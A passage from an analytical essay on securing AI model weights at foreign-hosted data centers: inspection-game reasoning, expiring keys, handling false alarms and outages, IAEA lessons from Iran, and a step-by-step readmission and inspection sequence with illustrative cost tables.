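| False alarms at honest sites | Takeovers caught | Host's average gain from a takeover | Host's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
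| 1% | 30% | +$40 million | Take over |
| 4% | 55% | −$10 million | Honor the agreement |
| 10% | 80% | −$60 million | Honor the agreement |

The developer should announce the 4% setting, the lowest false-alarm rate that still makes a takeover unprofitable. It then loses an average of $400,000 a round. If it used the same setting but left the host guessing whether it would inspect at all, it would lose an average of about $800,000.

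The host has to believe the announcement, but it may doubt it because a developer that expects good behavior is tempted to skip the check. Keys that expire automatically are more believable than a promise to act, since nobody has to decide anything when an outage happens.

These models also fit a data center badly in places. Some of Avenhaus's versions end with a thorough inspection that always detects any earlier violation, but a disk that was copied and put back may show no trace. They also assume that the inspector can conclusively resolve every false alarm. In Rothenstein and Zamir's *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, the inspector's loss grows steadily with the delay before detection, whereas most of a developer's loss could come in the hour when the weights become readable. Nobody knows a government's payoffs to the nearest $100 million, and a government that believes it is acting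 in an emergency may ignore the penalty.

### Evidence that is expensive to fake

A signal remains useful against an informed host if a captor must give up much more to fake it than an honest operator gives up to produce it. An operator's statement that a cable has failed requires no sacrifice in either case. But a host that wants a regional blackout as cover has to switch off its own factories and hospitals. A captor could still take advantage of an accidental blackout.

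Records outside the country are also hard to alter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes looking for hidden AI data centers using suppliers' documents, satellite and infrared images, and open sources such as news reports and social media posts. Some of these methods could also be used to check a suspicious outage. If an operator says it replaced a burned-out transformer, the foreign manufacturer should have an order for one. An infrared image might show whether a building that has supposedly shut down is still giving off heat, although it would stay warm for a while after a real shutdown.

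The developer can also ask for something an honest host can easily provide, such as letting an engineer already in the city look at the damaged equipment that afternoon. A captor would have to refuse or risk exposure. Refusal isn't proof of a takeover, because a fire brigade may close the site to everybody, but that closure should end within days.

Unpredictability works better for some checks than for others. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish remote surveillance, which the operator may not notice, from site visits, which it can observe and plan around. A foreign engineer needs a visa, so the host will usually know about a visit in advance. The developer can still vary which machines the engineer examines and choose them on the morning of the visit.

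The developer should also avoid visibly running out of inspections. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover, and an opponent who can count the visits. The inspector does better by openly committing to a randomized schedule, and the opponent complies as long as inspections remain. If the contract allows three visits a year and the developer has used them all by September, the host knows there will be no more inspections until January.

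The amount of checking needed depends on how quickly the developer must respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two countries, each of which could secretly resume. If the trailing country could catch up in 4.4 months rather than 12, deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The same reasoning applies to a single building, although the figures don't. If somebody publishes a faster way to read protected memory, the old inspection schedule may no longer deter anyone.

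### Making silence unprofitable

A developer that lets keys lapse while a site is silent doesn't have to judge who caused the silence. If a host stages a ten-day outage to use the model unobserved, keys that expire after four hours limit that use to four hours rather than 240, even if the developer believes the cover story.

This doesn't remove every reason to stage an outage. The host could still spend the ten days working on the hardware, or hope to defeat the software that enforces the expiry. It would gain most if the developer restored the keys as soon as the connection returned, without asking what happened during the outage.

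### When somebody wants a false alarm

A host might welcome a false alarm, although Avenhaus assumes that one hurts the inspected party too. The host could want evidence that the foreign company is unreliable, or grounds for ending a contract. It could also want the developer's staff to get so used to false alarms that they stop reacting, which would have the same effect as disabling a sensor. A third party, such as a hostile state or a criminal group, might only be able to put a cable out of service for three hours, and would welcome the developer then keeping the hospital's model offline for a week.

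The longer the response lasts, the more such an attacker gains. If the machines need an hour to restart after a three-hour cut, the total downtime is four hours, or 1.3 times what the attacker caused. If every loss of contact leads to a five-day wait for an inspection, the total is 123 hours, or 41 times as much. An alarm that anyone can trigger easily should therefore lead only to a short and reversible response. A longer response should require further evidence from a source the same attacker couldn't have influenced. This matters most for older models in public services.

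The frequency of alarms is evidence too. A site that loses contact at random an average of 12 times a year should have five or more losses in one month only about once in 23 years. Such a cluster needs an explanation, but the cause may be a single bad component that fails repeatedly, so the developer should check for one before suspecting the host.

The threshold should stay where it is until engineers know what set off the last five false alarms, because somebody may have provoked them to get the threshold raised. The newest model's keys should keep lapsing in the meantime.

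A contract can restore part of what Avenhaus assumes. If the operator earns nothing while its own equipment keeps the site offline, provoking an alarm costs it money. An honest operator would also lose money when its equipment failed by chance, so it may ask for a higher fee. A government with political aims may not care about the revenue.

### What to announce in advance

Openness deters a host only if the host understands what it would lose. In FlipIt, for example, if the developer announces how often it resets on average but keeps the exact times secret, it can choose a rate just high enough that the host never attacks. With the earlier costs, this raises the developer's payoff from 0.98 to 0.99. Van Dijk and colleagues found that, for some costs, a defender also gains by revealing the pattern of its random timing.

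A published threshold also helps honest hosts, because they can schedule maintenance and warn customers. But dishonest hosts can learn from it how much they can do without consequences, and the developer may have set the threshold wrongly.

| Matter | Announce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keys lapse during silence | Yes | The rule works even if the host knows it |
| Reasons that will never lead to suspension, such as a trade dispute | Yes | Reduces the fear of a foreign off-switch |
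| How an operator reports planned work | Yes | Fewer accidental alarms |
| Average rate of resets and checks | Usually | Deters, if the rate is high enough |
| Times of individual checks | No | The host could act just after one |
| Likelihood ratios and exact thresholds | No | The host could stay just below them |
| Names of staff who report | No | Their safety |

A host may have security reasons to resist monitoring. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can itself threaten security. A camera that shows the developer's racks may also show a neighboring tenant's, so a state that runs its own systems in the building could refuse the camera without planning a takeover. The developer and the host should agree on which sensors to allow before the machines arrive, because a refusal during a crisis is much harder to interpret.

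Suspension can also reveal what the developer knows. Van Dijk and colleagues note that a defender who has found an intruder often hides the discovery so that the intruder doesn't change methods. A developer that suspects covert access might want to keep watching for another day, but each renewal gives the captor more time with the weights. For the newest model, the delay is rarely worth it. The developer can refuse the next routine renewal, and it can also use a random restart if it announced months earlier that one might happen.

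The details of the rule won't stay secret forever, because employees change jobs and a host can learn from how the developer handles each outage. The developer should work out what a host that knew every threshold could do. If such a host could keep the newest model running indefinitely, the developer is relying too much on secrecy and should shorten the permissions.

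## What must be checked before a silent facility is trusted again?

When a silent site comes back online, its telemetry may look the same as before, because it describes only the current state of the machines. Somebody could have copied a disk during the silence and put it back, and every temperature, firmware version and attestation report would still be normal. The Italian activists' server came back in working order after the police had copied its contents and keys. Logs that the machines stored during the gap can help, but the host could have altered them, because the machines were in its building.

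Nuclear inspectors have dealt with gaps like this for decades, and their methods are the closest established practice. Nobody has publicly tried these methods on a seized AI facility, so applying them to one means reasoning by analogy.

### Seals, cameras and deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the UN-linked body that checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Because it can't post an inspector beside every container, an inspector measures the material once, then attaches a seal or sets up a camera. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the recording has no gaps, the old measurement still counts. Inspectors call this unbroken record *continuity of knowledge*. *Containment and surveillance*, a paper from the American laboratory Sandia, describes the equipment as a way to maintain that continuity between inspections. According to Nuclear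 Engineering International, it also means inspectors don't have to repeat their measurements as often.

A seal makes it hard to hide that something has been opened, though it doesn't keep anyone out. Once somebody breaks the seal or removes the camera, the record has a gap, and Georgia Tech explains that inspectors can't simply resume where they stopped. An accident can also leave a gap. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, radiation kept inspectors out and the cameras had no power, so the IAEA lost continuity of knowledge even though Japan hadn't tried to hide material.

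The agency also has timeliness goals, which are deadlines for detecting that a bomb's worth of material is missing. The goal is one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for such material in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. These deadlines roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into a weapon. A developer could base its own deadline on how long a captor would need to make the weights readable. Nobody has published that time, but it could be days, and a quarterly inspection would then come far too late.

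### What the IAEA lost in Iran

Under a 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA monitored Iranian workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran stopped applying the deal's monitoring terms in February 2021. Iran and the agency agreed that the monitoring equipment would keep recording and that the data would stay in Iran under seal, so that the agency could fill the gap in its records if Iran returned to the deal.

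Some of that data was lost after an incident in June 2021 damaged the agency's cameras at a workshop in Karaj. Bloomberg (2021) reported that inspectors examined the four cameras that September and found one destroyed, another badly damaged, and the destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium missing. Iran allowed replacements in December, but the agency couldn't be sure that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime. An AI developer that keeps its only copy of the sensor logs on site risks losing its record of what happened there in the same way.

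On 8 June 2022 Iran asked the IAEA to remove the equipment. Over the next three days inspectors took out 27 cameras and two other monitoring devices and stored them in Iran under seal. In *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (9 June 2022), the director general wrote that the agency might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the equipment was returned within three to four weeks.

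It had not returned by the September edition of *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), more than 12 weeks later. The agency said it would now need all of Iran's records, extra inspections and proof that the sealed recordings were complete. Even then, "considerable challenges would remain" in confirming how many centrifuges and how much heavy water (used in some reactors) Iran had. In November the IAEA (2022) wrote that five months without equipment would significantly affect its ability to recover. *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) states that the agency will not be able to restore its knowledge of Iran's centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

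A second gap began on 13 June 2025, when Israel started bombing Iranian nuclear sites, a campaign the United States later joined. The agency stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff for safety, and on 2 July Iran suspended cooperation by law. The gap began through no fault of the inspected country but continued because that country chose to prolong it. A data center could likewise close because of a missile strike and then stay closed by choice.

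The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began, and had verified all but 8 kg of it. After two and a half months without access, it said the next check was overdue. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) lists what the agency could no longer verify, including the size of the uranium stockpile, the number of centrifuges and whether enrichment had stopped.

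Little had changed by late November. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility, and the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Western governments were still pressing Iran on 19 November to let inspectors into the bombed sites.

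The agency is in an even worse position at a new enrichment plant in Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but that was the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material. Inspectors have no earlier measurements to compare with new ones. A developer should therefore record every chip, disk and seal before the first key release, because it can't create that baseline after a crisis.

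### Where the comparison fails

Even a perfect inventory of a silent facility wouldn't reveal the theft of model weights, because a captor can copy a 2-terabyte file and leave the original unchanged. Uranium is easier to check. If inspectors return to Iran, they can weigh it, and if somebody had taken 50 kg, the containers would hold 50 kg less. Even then, bomb damage might make it hard to account for all the material.

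In this respect the weights are more like the centrifuges. Inspectors can count the machines Iran shows them, but not those a workshop may have built unobserved and sent elsewhere.

A developer has one advantage over the agency, which can't make missing uranium useless. The developer can load a different model under new keys, so the site may become fit for use again even if nobody ever learns what happened to the old weights. Readmission therefore depends on the risk the site poses to the next model, and the developer has to deal with the possible loss of the old one separately.

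### The readmission sequence

The developer needs to save evidence before it reinstalls anything, and it should release keys only after it has finished checking the machines that will receive them.

| Step | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Establish the cause from independent sources | A false cover story | Somebody exploiting a real outage |
| 2. Match chips with their enrolled identities | Missing or substituted chips | Tampering with a chip that stayed, or that left and came back |
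| 3. Inspect seals and chassis | Careless or hurried opening | Skilled opening, or copying over the network |
| 4. Reinstall firmware | Altered code in the parts rewritten | Added hardware, or code in parts that nobody can rewrite |
| 5. Repeat attestation | Unapproved software at startup, if the chip is sound | Physical attacks and earlier copying |
| 6. Issue new keys | Use of old keys on newly encrypted weights | Use of old keys on old copies |
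| 7. Return the least sensitive models first | Nothing, but it limits the loss if an earlier step failed | A captor who waits for the newest model |

The developer should establish what caused the outage, who could reach the machines, and for how long. Even if the cause was a real fire, people who entered the building afterwards may have had access to the machines.

For the inventory, running machines can sign a challenge with their built-in keys, but somebody has to find and count the machines that are off. The inventory should include disks because they store the encrypted weights. If a disk is missing, the developer should assume that somebody has its contents, and should destroy the keys that would decrypt them.

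Checking a random sample of seals can easily miss a small number of opened servers. Suppose a captor has opened 125 of a site's 12,500 servers. An engineer who inspects 300 chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If the captor opened only one server, the chance falls to 2.4%, and one is enough to steal the model if each server holds a full copy. Battery-powered switches in every server that keep a signed log are more useful, because the developer can read all 12,500 logs.

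Many parts of a server have their own firmware, including the management processor, network cards, disks and accelerators. Malicious firmware could report a successful update while keeping itself in place. Where the hardware allows it, a technician should therefore copy the old firmware as evidence, then write the new version directly to the memory chip with an external tool rather than the machine's own update program.

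Repeating attestation confirms that the machine started with the approved software, but it doesn't show what anyone did to the machine before then. If a captor has extracted a chip's signing key, even the report of the current software may be false.

New keys help only if the developer also re-encrypts the weights and sends a fresh copy. The developer should replace network passwords and machine credentials at the same time, since a captor could have copied those too.

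The first model returned to the site could be one that anyone can already download. The model that was running before the silence could come next, because if a captor has already copied it, sending it back exposes little more than customers' new queries. The newest model should wait, because even a quiet month is only weak evidence that the site is safe. A captor who wants that model has good reason to behave until it arrives.

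### A 40-minute cable cut

Suppose a site loses its connection from 2:00 to 2:40 p.m. while its machines keep running. They renew their four-hour permissions every two hours, so the outage doesn't force any of them to stop.

The developer first checks the carrier's fault record and whether other networks on the cable lost traffic too. Then it collects the machines' stored heartbeats. Each machine records one every 10 seconds, so it should have 240 from the 40-minute gap, signed and numbered in order. If a machine is missing numbers 60 to 119, it was off or frozen for about ten minutes. The developer also reads the restart counters and the chassis switches, and runs a fresh attestation check on every server, which takes about 21 minutes.

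Forty minutes is long enough to send stolen weights over a fast link, but the captor would first need them in readable form. Physical attacks on the hardware protection generally require opening a server, and often restarting it, which would show up in the switch log or the heartbeats. A captor who had prepared everything beforehand might avoid both. But that captor could have acted on any other day, so the cable cut adds little reason to suspect a theft.

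If the records are complete, the developer can keep renewing permissions without reinstalling firmware or sending anyone to the site. Keeping the site idle until engineers could fly in would cost tens of millions of dollars. If two servers have unexplained gaps in their records, the developer can refuse keys to those two and run the full sequence only on them.

### A three-week closure

Suppose a fire breaks out in the electrical room, and the local authorities send everyone home and control entry for three weeks. They may have good reasons, as the fire service did when Amazon had to wait for permission to restore power in the UAE. But people the developer doesn't know have had up to 504 hours with its machines, while no sensor was sending data to anyone abroad.

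Even if the developer can prove that the fire was real, it still needs to run nearly the same checks as after a takeover, because an honest official could have left a door open to somebody else. Normal heartbeats after the closure are very weak evidence that the facility is secure, since the machines were off for most of that time.

The keys expired within hours, so the captor, if there was one, may not have managed to read the weights. They could still be stolen when the site reopens, because someone could have left behind a device that reads protected memory. If the developer then released keys because the site had passed attestation, the device would give the captor access to the weights.

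The site therefore needs the whole sequence, with engineers present. If opening and inspecting a server takes half an hour, 20 engineers working eight hours a day would need 39 days to check 12,500 servers. Keeping all 100,000 chips idle for that long would cost about $280 million. The engineers could finish a block of 500 servers in less than two days, so it makes sense to reopen the site in blocks, each behind a locked and sealed partition so that nobody can tamper with machines already checked.

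#### Replacing the hardware or leaving

After three weeks of unobserved access, even thorough checks may leave too much doubt to run the newest model at the site. In this example, whose figures are all invented, theft of the model would cost $4 billion. There is a 5% chance that the checks missed tampering in the old hardware, and a 1% chance that someone tampers with new hardware on its way to the site. Checks cost $10 million, new chips cost $40,000 each, and leaving the site costs $300 million. The table gives the total expected cost for two estimates of the chance that the host later takes over the site and steals the model.

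| Option | Cost before any theft | Total if later theft has a 3% chance | Total if later theft has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check and keep the old hardware | $10 million | $330 million | $610 million |
| Replace 2,000 chips | $90 million | $250 million | $530 million |
| Replace 10,000 chips | $410 million | $570 million | $850 million |
| Leave the site | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million |

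Replacing the hardware lowers the chance of hidden tampering by 4 percentage points. That reduction is worth $160 million, the price of 4,000 chips, so replacement is cheaper than keeping the old hardware if the model needs fewer than 4,000 chips. The old chips could still run less valuable models, which would make replacement somewhat more attractive.

Installing new chips doesn't reduce the risk that the same authorities will close the same doors again. If that risk is high, leaving is the cheapest option. The developer could also stay and run only models it could accept losing. It would need to compare the income it gives up by doing so with the $300 million cost of leaving.

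### If the host refuses entry

The IAEA can't get access in Iran, even though a treaty backs its inspections. Iran told the agency in February 2026 that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The host of a damaged data center could give similar reasons for refusing inspectors, and those reasons might be true.

If an operator keeps a developer out of both a burned hall and an intact one nearby, the refusal at the intact hall is stronger evidence of a takeover. Bomb damage may explain why Iran refused inspectors entry to the sites hit in 2025. But in the months before the agency's June 2026 report, inspectors also had no access to ten facilities unaffected by those attacks, apart from Bushehr. Renewed fighting from late February gave Iran a safety argument for those facilities too. The developer should choose which hall to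 see, because a host can open the one that matters least.

Escalation can be slow. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 but held off reporting it to the UN Security Council at four meetings through March 2026 (UK government, *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran*, 2026). The board voted to report it that September, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions (The Express Tribune, 2026). In October the agency's chief was still urging Iran to grant access, at a Security Council meeting (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). A developer has only a contract, but it can withhold keys throughout the escalation without needing a vote.

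The agency has meanwhile relied on satellite images. These showed damage and regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles carried. Such images would be even less useful for an AI facility. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that one state can learn little about another's computing without its cooperation, and they are more hopeful about checks that both sides take part in.

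A host that distrusts the developer's engineers may accept inspectors from the chip manufacturer, a commercial inspection firm or a neutral country. They could do the work if the developer chooses which servers to inspect and the inspectors bring their own tools. An inspector whom the host picks and pays wouldn't qualify. American export officials might also ask to see the chips, but they would need the host government's permission. The contract should name two or three acceptable inspectors before the machines arrive.

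A host that refuses a full inspection may agree to a smaller request. The IAEA offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design documents in Tehran if Iran wouldn't show them at the site, and in November it proposed "incremental steps" toward the inspectors' return. An operator could bring out 20 servers whose serial numbers the developer has picked that morning, and engineers could examine them at a laboratory. This would suit a host that doesn't want inspectors near another customer's secrets in the building. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would remove that reason for refusing.

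The developer should give the site no new keys for any model worth stealing until an inspector it trusts has seen the hardware, whatever the host's reason. The developer also needs a deadline for ending the wait. Idle chips cost $7.2 million a day, so six weeks of waiting costs as much as leaving the site in the earlier example. Inspectors can be kept out for much longer than that, as the IAEA has been waiting 17 months to return to the bombed sites.
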